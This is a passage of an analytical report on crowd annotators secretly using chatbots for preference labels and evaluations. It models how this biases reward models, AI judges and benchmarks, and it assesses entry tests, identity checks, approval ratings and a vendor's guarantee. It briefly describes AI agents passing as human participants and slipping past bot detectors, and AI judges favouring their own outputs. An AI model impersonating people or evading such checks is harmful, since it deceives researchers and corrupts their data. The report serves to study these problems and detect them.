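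*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) trains one image generator on human labels for a quarter of the data, another on those labels plus AI labels for the rest, which it treats as correct, and a third on human labels for all the data. Training a further version with some AI labels passed off as human would directly measure the damage from hidden AI use.

### The case that AI labels are better

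So far this section has treated the human majority's choice as the right answer, but human labels have serious problems too. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people on Prolific compared AI answers and then explained their choices. On some comparisons, the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. If annotators can't recognise their own choices a moment later, a chatbot might label answers better.

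Some of the best evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which built a set of carefully checked human labels and measured how often other labelling methods agreed with them.

| How the labels were made | Agreement on objective comparisons | Agreement on subjective comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models and people together | 87% | 77% |
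| The same, with similar human-labelled examples for the AI models | 93% | 84% |

People beat AI models by 6 points on objective comparisons and by 13 on subjective ones. But the checked labels came from people who could use search engines and AI models, which favors methods that also use AI. The AI judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are stronger.

The researchers also tested how different ways of checking existing preference data affected the reward model. Its average score across several tests started at 71.0. Checking by AI models alone added 0.1 points. Checking by people added 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which allowed search engines and AI assistants.

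On these figures, unaided people were barely more useful than AI models, and people who used AI were by far the most useful. That is a problem for any buyer who treats all AI use as cheating. But the procedure forbade annotators from relying entirely on AI and made them responsible for the final choice. An annotator who asks a chatbot to run some code is still doing what the buyer wanted if they then decide for themselves which answer is better, rather than pasting in both answers and copying the chatbot's verdict.

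Human labels can improve accuracy even when the AI model is more accurate than the people. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 pieces of text from research abstracts into five categories. GPT-4 was right 83.6% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the best method of combining the workers' labels. Combining the workers' labels with GPT-4's raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. If the workers had all copied GPT-4, the combined labels would have been right only 83.6% of the time.

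A small amount of human labelling can also be effective. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained models on labels that a program assigned using a language model's internal signals. In one comparison, four human judges preferred the resulting model 76.2% of the time over one trained on 50,000 original labels. With a different training method, the machine-labelled model did worse.

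### Facts, tastes and experience

Whether an AI-made label improves the data depends on what the annotator is judging. Suppose A and B are two proofs, and 65% of annotators prefer A because it reads well, although it contains a mistake. An AI model that picks A only 10% of the time is right more often than they are. Once more than 27% of the labels are AI-made, most labels favour B and the buyer is better off. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found AI models more efficient and reliable than its human annotators at judging maths and code.

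But a proof-checker can't determine whether a condolence letter sounds sincere, how blunt a chatbot should be about someone's business plan, or whether a night-shift nurse would find an explanation useful. In these cases the buyer wants to know what people think, and 65% is the answer. An AI model may predict that answer well, but the buyer can't tell how well without asking people who answer for themselves.

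Even correcting grammar involves taste. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people compared pairs of corrections that AI judges had already compared. The AI judges matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when they were unanimous and 57.9% of the time when they were split. The people chose corrections that rewrote the sentence 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the AI judges. A grammar tool trained on the AI labels would probably rewrite less than people want. The percentages are rough because the four people reached a consensus on only 50 of the 100 pairs.

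### Two harms

AI-made labels corrupt the data only when the AI model's choices differ from those the buyer wanted, but the buyer pays the human price for them either way. If a $500,000 contract buys 100,000 labels at $5 each and a fifth of them are AI-made, the buyer has spent $100,000 on labels that an AI model would have supplied for less than $200.

A buyer who pays for human labels but receives AI-made ones can overpay without getting worse data. An AI-made label may be more accurate than the human label it replaced on a maths problem, though it may be less accurate on a question of taste.

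In both cases, the buyer loses the human information that an AI model couldn't have supplied. Zhang and colleagues measure this information in multiple-choice labels by looking for agreement between workers that the buyer's own AI labels can't explain.

Suppose an AI model matches the majority of people on 70% of comparisons, a careful annotator does so on 80%, and their mistakes are independent. If the AI model chooses A, the probability that most people prefer A is 70%. It rises to 90% if the annotator also chooses A, and falls to 37% if the annotator chooses B, in which case the buyer should switch to B. Using both labels, the buyer gets 80% of comparisons right. If the annotator had copied the AI model, the buyer would have gotten only 70% right.

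If the AI model were right 95% of the time, a single annotator's disagreement would lower the probability of A only to 83%, and the buyer would still choose A. One more human label is therefore worth less as AI models get better at predicting people, except on comparisons where the AI model is unreliable.

Buyers can also remove the information that human labels add. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares ways of cleaning preference data. One method treats a label as wrong if an AI judge disagrees with it, then deletes or reverses it. On questions of taste, this removes the labels on which people and the AI differ and keeps every label that an annotator copied from the same AI model. In the running example, cleaning the data with an AI judge that favors B would delete all the labels for A, including those from the 65% of careful annotators who preferred it.

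### AI taste and fewer opinions

Besides favoring long answers, AI judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes first and answers from models similar to themselves, as Xia and colleagues note. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also cites research in which AI judges favored their own writing.

This self-preference matters most when the two answers come from different models. Suppose people are evenly split between an answer from ChatGPT and one from a rival, but ChatGPT picks its own answer 60% of the time when annotators use it to decide. If 30% of the labels are made this way, the labels favour ChatGPT's answer 53% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a shift of the same size to illustrate how a reward model can learn a small, consistent bias from its labels, which training then makes more visible. If β is 0.1, as before, a language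 model that starts out equally likely to produce either style will produce ChatGPT's 77% of the time after training, so the rival's training data would have pushed its model towards sounding like ChatGPT.

AI-made labels can also hide disagreement without changing which answer wins. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A, and the AI model that annotators use always picks A. If 30% of the labels are AI-made, A's recorded share rises to 79%, and the reward gap between the two answers grows from 0.85 to 1.32. The AI-made summaries described earlier were also more alike than human ones.

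This may hardly matter to a developer who trains a chatbot to give everyone the majority's favorite answer, since training already pushes the model close to always writing A. It matters more if the developer uses disagreement to decide when the chatbot should ask what the user wants, or to adapt it to different groups. Both uses depend on the minority's labels, and AI-made labels make those look like mistakes.

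### When model collapse applies

Model collapse is a decline in quality and variety that can occur when developers train each model in a series on text from the previous one. Each model tends to leave out some of the rarer material in its training data, so the next has less of it to learn from.

Preference labels record choices between existing answers rather than supplying text for a model to imitate, so a contaminated batch shifts the reward model, but the error doesn't grow by itself. It could grow if the annotators' chatbot had learned from contaminated labels, but a steady supply of careful labels prevents this. For example, if 30% of the labels are always AI-made and each new chatbot learns exactly the preferences in the previous data, an initial 55-point error in the chatbot leaves an error of 16.5 points in the first set of data, 5 in the second and 1.5 in the third.

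If every new chatbot also added a bias of five points, the error would settle at about 2 points with 30% AI-made labels, and at 26 points with 84%. With no human labels at all, it would rise by five points each round until it reached its maximum. Something like model collapse can therefore happen to preference labels, but only when people make almost none of the labels.

Model collapse is more relevant when annotators write example answers, because the language model learns to imitate that text directly. Developers already use AI-written answers for much of this training, and they can choose which model writes the answers and filter the results. When they pay people to write instead, they may want vocabulary, experience and ideas that their models lack. An annotator who submits a chatbot's answer sells them more of what they already have, and they can't correct for it because the answer is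 labeled as human-written.

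## What AI-made labels do to evaluations

Developers also use human judgements to evaluate models after training. An AI-made label in an evaluation changes the model's score but not the model itself, and developers use these scores to compare models and decide which AI judges to trust.

### Human judgement as the yardstick

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from real work in 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and their choices are used to rank the models. The professional's work also sets the pass mark. The experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the professional's. Their choices are also used to test whether an AI grader could replace them. OpenAI's grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts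 agreed with one another 71% of the time.

AI use could distort all three measurements. Suppose a model made a fifth of the graders' choices and picked the AI-written work 65% of the time. Under the mixing formula used for training labels, 47.6% would become 51.1%, and the model being tested would seem to have overtaken the professionals. Or suppose the professionals had a model write a fifth of the "human" work. A model under test would win about half of those comparisons, so one that beats real professionals 30% of the time would score 34%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's experts did either, but each comparison took over an hour, so a shortcut would have saved them a lot of time.

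AI-made material reaches research data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, including 58 who had done so to evaluate model outputs. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed AI-made answers, and six of those 44 had kept such answers and treated them no differently. Readers of published evaluations often can't judge the risk. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used human evaluation and found that only about half included the guidelines for the evaluators.

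### A judge that looks more human than it is

Buyers usually test an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. Suppose a judge truly agrees with people 70% of the time, but 20% of the "human" labels are AI-made and agree with the judge 90% of the time. The measured agreement is then:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%

Whether 74% is good enough depends on how often people agree with each other, and AI-made labels distort that agreement rate too. In the next table, careful annotators agree 75% of the time, so the judge is really five points worse than a person. The table assumes that AI-made labels differ from the judge's choices at random.

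| AI-made share of "human" labels | Judge's measured agreement with "people" | "People's" measured agreement with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 72% | 73% |
| 20% | 74% | 72% |
| 30% | 76% | 72% |

Once about 15% of the labels are AI-made, the judge seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another. A buyer would normally discover a poor judge by comparing it with human labels, but here the AI-made labels mixed in with them make it look good. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) uses the term "circular validation" for one AI validating another's output, and in this case the buyer doesn't know it is happening.

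As with training labels, the buyer can correct for this only by knowing what share of the labels is AI-made. A buyer who assumed the 8% found on Prolific in 2025 would get a corrected figure of 72.6% instead of the true 70%, and one who assumed the 33% found there in 2023 would get 66.1%.

The same thing can happen when a buyer tests a reward model. In the earlier example, 65% of people prefer the short answer A, but 30% of the labels are AI-made and A wins only 48.5% of all labels. If the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, a reward model that wrongly ranks B above A scores 51.5% on this comparison and one that ranks A above B scores 48.5%, so the buyer would pick the wrong model.

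### Testing whether a judge can replace people

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. The test takes three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and measures how well the three agree, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It repeats this on many random samples of the data. The judge passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for sampling error. An earlier test, from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), works only when the same people have labelled every item, which is rare for preference labels.

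Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 data sets. The models passed in 35% of the pairings, or 47% when each used its best prompting method. The test seems sound when the human labels are genuine. On a set of images with known answers, eight of the nine judge set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

However, Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors the judge shares with the annotators. In a simulation where people and the judge shared a bias, the test still passed inferior judges less than 5% of the time. But an annotator who copies the judge's answers shares all of its errors, which is a more extreme case than the simulated one.

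In 49 of the 71 passes under the standard prompt, agreement rose when the judge replaced a person. Omar and colleagues take this to suggest that the judge is a better choice than another recruit from the same pool. Agreement could also rise because some of the remaining people had used a similar model, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The test is least informative for many preference labels. On most of the data sets in which people compared AI-generated outputs, human agreement was below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. The test allows a larger drop in agreement when people already disagree a lot, and when human agreement is below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can sometimes pass. Careless clicking can also help a bad judge pass, because it lowers human agreement.

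### Errors in questions written by experts

Evaluation sets can be badly wrong even when specialists write them. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review the questions and answers, using AI models' attempts as a cross-check. Only 668 questions passed as released. The experts repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

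In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics tests. On one set of 50 questions, they repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grading method, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

The model's rise from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret. The physicists audited only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and the corrected set has 116 questions instead of 202. Removing 86 questions that a model always gets wrong would raise a score of 47.3% to 82%, even if nothing was wrong with them.

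None of these studies attributes the errors to AI use, and AI-made answers would probably raise scores rather than lower them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and ten of the reference answers are wrong. If the experts made those ten mistakes themselves, the model loses credit for about seven correct answers and scores about 63%. If the experts copied those ten wrong answers from a chatbot that makes the same mistakes as the model, the model gains credit for ten wrong answers and scores 80%.

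The inflated score is also harder to catch. Ansari and colleagues investigated because low scores did not fit physicists' experience with the models. An audit of failed questions also misses any question where the model's wrong answer matches a wrong label, because that answer is marked correct.

Other checks have a similar weakness. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses correlations in models' results to pick out suspicious questions for experts to review. The experts found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. This method might miss a wrong answer copied from AI, because strong models would tend to give the same answer and be marked correct, as they are on sound questions.

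The question writers in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) could see one another's questions and answers, and an AI model then reviewed every question for errors. In the last stage, the writers re-examined only the questions that no model had solved. Many had already revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies. Such revisions can correct real mistakes, but they can also lead a writer towards a mistake that the models share.

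### When people see an AI's answer first

Honest annotators can also produce labels that favour an AI model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people sorted 200 quotations from community conversations about Covid-19 into themes. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. People who worked without help chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested. Groups that could see GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not the page said the suggestions came from AI.

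The researchers then used the human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's answers were the same. The suggestions also changed the findings about the community. "Basing decisions on data" appeared as a reason for vaccination decisions 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

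Those quotations often had several defensible labels, but *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) tested pre-filled answers on a task with right answers. In the study, 2,784 people checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors in digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

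People who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of people made no clear difference. People made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure, which suggests that even a little extra work discourages corrections.

The 31% isn't good evidence that people defer to AI, because the rules were difficult and nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions. On one table, the suggested figure was correct, but people needed to know the rules to see why. Only 21% accepted it, but everyone would have if they had trusted the AI blindly.

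*Modernizing Ground Truth* cites other research in which AI suggestions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) notes that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestions. Even an annotator who conscientiously checks a chatbot's answer may therefore give the buyer a label that leans towards it. To get an independent judgement, the buyer needs people to answer before they see a model's answer.

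### Why small sets are fragile but easier to check

Evaluation sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so each bad label matters more. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, checked its AI judge on 90 items. Six annotators labelled 30 each and agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time overall. If one of them had copied the judge's labels, the other five would have agreed with it only 84% of the time. One such annotator among hundreds would barely affect a training set.

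*MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, compared its AI grader with human raters on 50 tasks. The grader agreed with the raters on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the raters agreed with one another on 99.8%. The most likely reason for such high agreement among the raters is that the criteria were very clear, but raters who all consulted the same chatbot could also agree that often.

Small samples also make inflation hard to notice. If a judge agrees with 74 of 100 human labels, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 82% because of sampling error alone.

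But a buyer can afford to check an evaluation much more thoroughly than a training set. Suppose the buyer suspects that the judge's 74% is inflated and pays specialists to label comparisons under supervision, without access to a chatbot. The buyer needs about 2,000 supervised labels and 2,000 original ones to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing 74% from 70%. At ten minutes a label and $50 an hour, the supervised labels cost about $17,000. Relabelling 100,000 training comparisons this way would cost more than $800,000, well above the typical $500,000 contract.

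Checking costs more when each judgement takes a long time. OpenAI's test uses nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each and $50 an hour, they would cost about $99,000. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the AI grader as a cheaper option but still recommend human experts. If a fifth of the expert labels used to test that grader had been AI-made, and it had agreed with those 90% of the time and with the human-made ones 66% of the time, its measured agreement would have been 71%, the same as between human experts.

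## Entry tests, credentials and guarantees

Because checking finished work is expensive, buyers and vendors also try to screen annotators before the work begins. They set entry tests, ask for degrees and inspect identity documents, and one company offers a refund if an AI agent gets past its checks. The economists Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize with Akerlof, worked out when such measures can succeed.

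### Why a signal must cost bad workers more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer finds out only later what the person can do. Until then the employer has to rely on signals such as education, which applicants can acquire by spending money, time or effort. Spence showed that a signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if less productive people have to spend more to get it, because if everyone had to spend the same, everyone would have the same reason to get it.

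In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study, because they would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, while the more productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything useful.

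Signalling can still leave everyone worse off. If half the workers are more productive, half are less productive, and nobody studies, the employer pays them all 1.5. With the study requirement, the more productive workers keep 1.25 after the cost of studying, and the less productive get 1.

### An entry test before and after chatbots

Suppose passing a qualification test costs a careful annotator $20 in time and effort and a careless one $80, and entry to a better pool of work is worth $50 to either. The careful annotator gains $30 by taking the test and the careless one would lose $30, so only the careful one takes it. The buyer can therefore treat a pass as evidence of care.

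If a chatbot cuts a careless annotator's cost of passing the test to $10, both careful and careless annotators pass, and the buyer learns nothing from the credential. Buyers will then pay less for work from the pool, which makes entry worth less. If the value of entry falls to between $10 and $20, only careless annotators will still take the test, so a pass becomes evidence of carelessness.

Buyers may keep requiring the test even if it doesn't help them tell careful annotators from careless ones. Spence showed that a job requirement can persist in this way because employers assume that anyone who doesn't meet it is a poor worker. If 50 careful and 50 careless annotators all take the test, they spend a total of $1,500 with no benefit to the buyer.

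The example also overstates how well the original test works, because entry is usually worth more to someone who plans to use AI. At $12 a batch, in the earlier example, a careful annotator makes $2 and an AI user makes $11. A pool that offers 25 batches is worth $50 to the careful annotator and $275 to the AI user, who would spend $80 to get in. The test deters AI users only if they expect the vendor to catch them before they finish their eighth batch. Once a chatbot has cut the cost of passing to $10, they recover it with one batch.

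### What happened to tailored job applications

Written proposals on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs, are a real example of a signal losing its value. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs were tailored to the job description. Before chatbots, an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort and predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

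After chatbots spread, how well a proposal was tailored to a job no longer predicted whether the worker would complete it, and employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to come from people who had put in less effort.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers the months around that tool's launch in April 2023. Workers used it for 16.8% of all applications. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for them. Employers relied more on reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%.

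Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs when employers had to choose mostly on price. This resembles a mild lemons problem, since average wages fell by only 5%.

Cui and colleagues found no change in actual wages, hiring or job completion over the five months after the tool's launch, though they call this result preliminary. The signal clearly lost much of its value, but the harm to the market is less certain. Reputation may be a poor replacement for the signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other characteristics employers could see explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

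### Letting annotators sort themselves

Screening differs from signalling in that the buyer acts first, offering a choice that leads good and bad sellers to separate themselves. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, considered insurers that can't tell which customers are accident-prone. An insurer can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a lower one. Accident-prone customers choose full cover and careful ones accept partial cover, so the insurer can tell them apart. Only the careful customers are worse off than if insurers could already tell, because they go without the full cover they would have bought at a fair price.

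A buyer of labels could do something similar. Suppose one contract pays $3 a batch and openly allows AI. The other pays $12 a batch, or nothing if the earlier detector (80% detection rate, 5% false positive rate) flags the batch.

| Contract | Careful annotator's average profit | AI user's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3, AI allowed | −$7.00 | $2.00 |
| $12, checked | $1.40 | $1.40 |

Annotators who use AI choose the first contract, and careful annotators choose the second. Careful annotators pay for this sorting, as the honest side does in the insurance market, because false flags cost them an average of 60 cents a batch.

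The arrangement can be unstable. If almost everyone is careful, a rival buyer can drop the check and pay everyone $12, which both groups prefer. Another buyer can then attract the careful annotators by restoring the check and paying $13, which leaves them $2.35 a batch. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that a competitive market of this kind may have no equilibrium. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later showed that an equilibrium always exists if firms and customers can also choose what information to disclose.

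### Tests, interviews and degrees

An online test can keep out most AI agents. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* describes "cognitive traps", visual questions that are easy for people and hard for AI models. The traps caught 97.1% of 526 AI agents, while ordinary attention checks caught 2.3%. The traps also wrongly flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people. At those rates, if 900 people and 100 agents applied to a vendor, about 863 people and three agents would pass.

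But a person can solve the visual puzzle unaided and then use a chatbot for the paid work. The puzzle is no harder for that person than for a careful annotator, so it fails Spence's condition for what seems to be the most common kind of AI use.

A live interview or a supervised test stops applicants from using a chatbot. In the example, this raises the cost of passing from $10 back to $80 for people who can't do the work themselves. It doesn't screen out people who can do the work but would rather not, because they pass as easily as those who will do it.

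People may also behave differently when someone is watching. Before their online survey, Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot in which they randomly assigned 88 student volunteers to use AI or not. Some habits common in the online survey, such as browsing other websites, did not appear in the pilot. A supervised test therefore shows an annotator's ability, but it is weaker evidence of how they will work at home.

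Degrees have the same limitation. A law degree is still harder for a weak student to earn than for a strong one, so it is still a reasonable signal of legal knowledge. But Spence pointed out that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. People who will later paste comparisons into a chatbot don't necessarily find law school harder than people who won't.

Some entry requirements take no money or effort to meet. Aquilina, Li and Lin (*Whose Assessment of Distress?*, 2026) recruited veterans, mothers and members of other groups through Prolific to judge whether posts from their own communities showed distress, then used the answers to evaluate AI models. They matched participants to communities by self-description. There is no sign that anyone lied, but someone who isn't a veteran can tick "veteran" as easily as someone who is.

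### Who holds the account and who does the work

New participants on Prolific must submit an identity document and a live video selfie. Prolific puts the system's false acceptance rate at one in 10,000 and says that an AI agent can't currently create an account without a human present. These checks make it hard for a program to sign up, but a real person who intends to use AI for the work can pass them as easily as a careful annotator can.

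The account holder may not be the person who does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified accounts on annotation and survey platforms, including Prolific and Scale AI's Outlier. People in Europe and North America can pass the identity check, hand the account to someone in a poorer country and split the pay. The worker connects through a service that makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the account holder's country. One worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account paid them half the earnings.

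When AlgorithmWatch asked whether Outlier could be sure who was doing its tasks, the company replied that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it monitors behaviour and investigates suspicious accounts. These checks seem to have some effect, since one person who managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of their accounts.

Splitting the pay with an account's owner makes careful work less attractive to the renter. Half of a $12 batch is $6, which doesn't cover the $10 cost of careful work but leaves an AI user with a $5 profit. Renting an account doesn't prove that a worker uses AI, though. Careful work may cost much less than $10 for someone in Kenya with few well-paid alternatives. Some of the workers AlgorithmWatch contacted described themselves as experienced, and one said that poor work leads to suspension.

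Identity checks are more useful for keeping dismissed annotators out. A banned annotator who could otherwise open a new account for free has to find someone else's, and the market for such accounts also has a lemons problem. A seller charged AlgorithmWatch's reporter $70 for an account, then another $30, then asked for $50 more and never handed over the account.

### Approval ratings

Everyone in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rating above 98%, including the many suspected AI users on Mechanical Turk. A rating can reveal bad work only if buyers reject it, and they rarely do. According to Prolific, buyers there rejected 0.5% of responses in 2025. Someone who submits only AI-made work keeps a 98% rating as long as buyers reject no more than one response in 50.

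Buyers have little reason to reject work, since rejecting it takes time, may punish an honest worker, and mostly benefits whoever hires that worker next. Xu and Malkin paid all their participants, including those they suspected of using AI, so their survey probably did nothing to lower those participants' ratings.

Two recent studies of Mechanical Turk suggest that a high rating there is almost worthless. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, and on the platforms Prolific and Connect they did for most pairs. On Mechanical Turk, people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite in 26 of the 27 pairs.

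Kay then repeated the study with workers who had completed more than 500 tasks and had approval ratings above 95%, and the result was again 26 out of 27. Of these workers, 61% failed at least one common check for carelessness, compared with 47% of workers recruited without any requirements. When Kay asked the experienced workers whether they were a large language model, 22.5% said some version of yes and 34% answered "English", which looks more like careless reading than an admission.

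Requiring many completed tasks may favour careless people, because they can complete 500 tasks sooner. The 61% is consistent with this, although Kay attributes it to buyers not rejecting careless work.

Approval ratings were already becoming unreliable before ChatGPT. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) noted that a 95% approval rating no longer ensured good data. By then CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit on Mechanical Turk, had itself vetted about 165,000 workers and blocked about 65,000 of them.

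Amazon also awards a "Masters" qualification, which workers keep only if they continue to pass its statistical monitoring. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested 1,331 workers and found that Masters almost never missed an attention check and answered reworded questions consistently. Workers with approval ratings of at least 95% missed many checks and were inconsistent. Continued monitoring could explain the difference, because careless workers would be more likely to lose the status. But AI models also pass attention checks, so the result is stronger evidence that Masters are careful than that they work without AI.

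Workers with the Masters qualification are also scarce, and few buyers ask for them. Shimoni and Axelrod examined 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used Mechanical Turk and found that one required the qualification, while about a quarter relied on a 95% approval threshold.

Better selection can save money even when each response costs more. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, the Prolific-funded study of 5,200 respondents, found that platforms with their own vetted participants produced better data than marketplaces that pass on people from many sources. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) puts the cost of a participant who met a 90% quality threshold at $8.26 on the vetted platforms and $74.43 on the marketplaces. Bradley runs Prolific, one of the vetted platforms, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation.

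### Prolific's guarantee

A vendor can also back its claims with money. Since 31 March 2026 Prolific has promised buyers twice the cost of any response in which its check detects an AI agent. Bradley presents the promise as a way to show that the company stands behind its checks.

In principle this guarantee is a good signal, because it costs a bad vendor more. If every agent were caught, a vendor with agents behind 1% of its responses would pay out 2% of its revenue, and one with 16% would pay out 32%. Vendors also pass much of their revenue on to participants. If each kept a quarter, the first would give up 8% of what it keeps, while the second would owe more than it keeps and so couldn't afford to make the same promise.

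However, Prolific decides which cases count. Under its *100% Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, a buyer receives money only if Prolific's bot check rates a response "low authenticity", and the company's decisions are "final and binding". *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* excludes "mixed" ratings, the buyer's own suspicions and evidence from any other detector. The company says this is because other methods are less accurate and often flag honest people.

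The cost of the promise therefore depends on the vendor's detector as well as on its participants:

payout as a share of revenue = 2 × true share of agents × share of agents the vendor's tool catches

| True share of agents | Share the vendor's tool catches | Payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100% | 2% |
| 16% | 100% | 32% |
| 16% | 50% | 16% |
| 16% | 6% | 2% |

A vendor with many agents and a poor detector pays about as much as one with few agents and a perfect detector, so a buyer can't tell them apart by the promise alone. A vendor also pays more if it improves its detector.

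*Introducing authenticity checks* (Haycraft Mee, 2026) says that Prolific's tool has checked more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them as AI agents. Paying buyers twice the cost of each flagged submission would come to about 0.08% of what they spent on all the checked submissions. The flag rate could be this low because Prolific's entry checks work very well, or because the tool misses agents built to evade it.

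The payment is also worth less than it sounds because Prolific pays in credits that buyers can spend only on its platform. Under its terms, Prolific can change or cancel the offer at any time without notice.

For buyers of human feedback, the guarantee's most important exclusion is people who paste in answers from ChatGPT. Prolific checks for this separately, but the results don't count towards the guarantee. If they did, and the 8% that Xu and Malkin found on Prolific were typical, a double refund would cost 16% of revenue. Prolific's own audit flagged only 0.99% of participants for AI-generated responses, which would lower the cost to about 2%.

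The guarantee covers studies run on three outside survey tools. Prolific also has its own tool for AI data work, AI TaskBuilder. Haycraft Mee lists only the check for pasted text as available there, and that check works only on written answers. A buyer who collects preference labels through AI TaskBuilder therefore has neither the guarantee nor an authenticity check for clicks.

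## Spot audits and golden questions

Entry tests and guarantees don't stop an annotator who passes every check and then pastes the paid work into a chatbot. To deter that, a buyer has to check the work itself and penalise people whose work fails. A spot audit checks a random part of the delivered work, with consequences for the annotator. A golden question is a task with a known answer, mixed unmarked into ordinary work. Both methods are fairly good at catching people who click at random, but the usual versions miss people who copy an AI model's answers.

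### How much auditing is enough

In the running example, using AI saves an annotator $9 a batch. Suppose the buyer audits a random share of batches and penalises anyone whose batch the check flags. Careful annotators will sometimes pay the penalty too, because of false positives, so AI use is deterred only by the extra risk it brings. An annotator who cares only about money will work carefully if:

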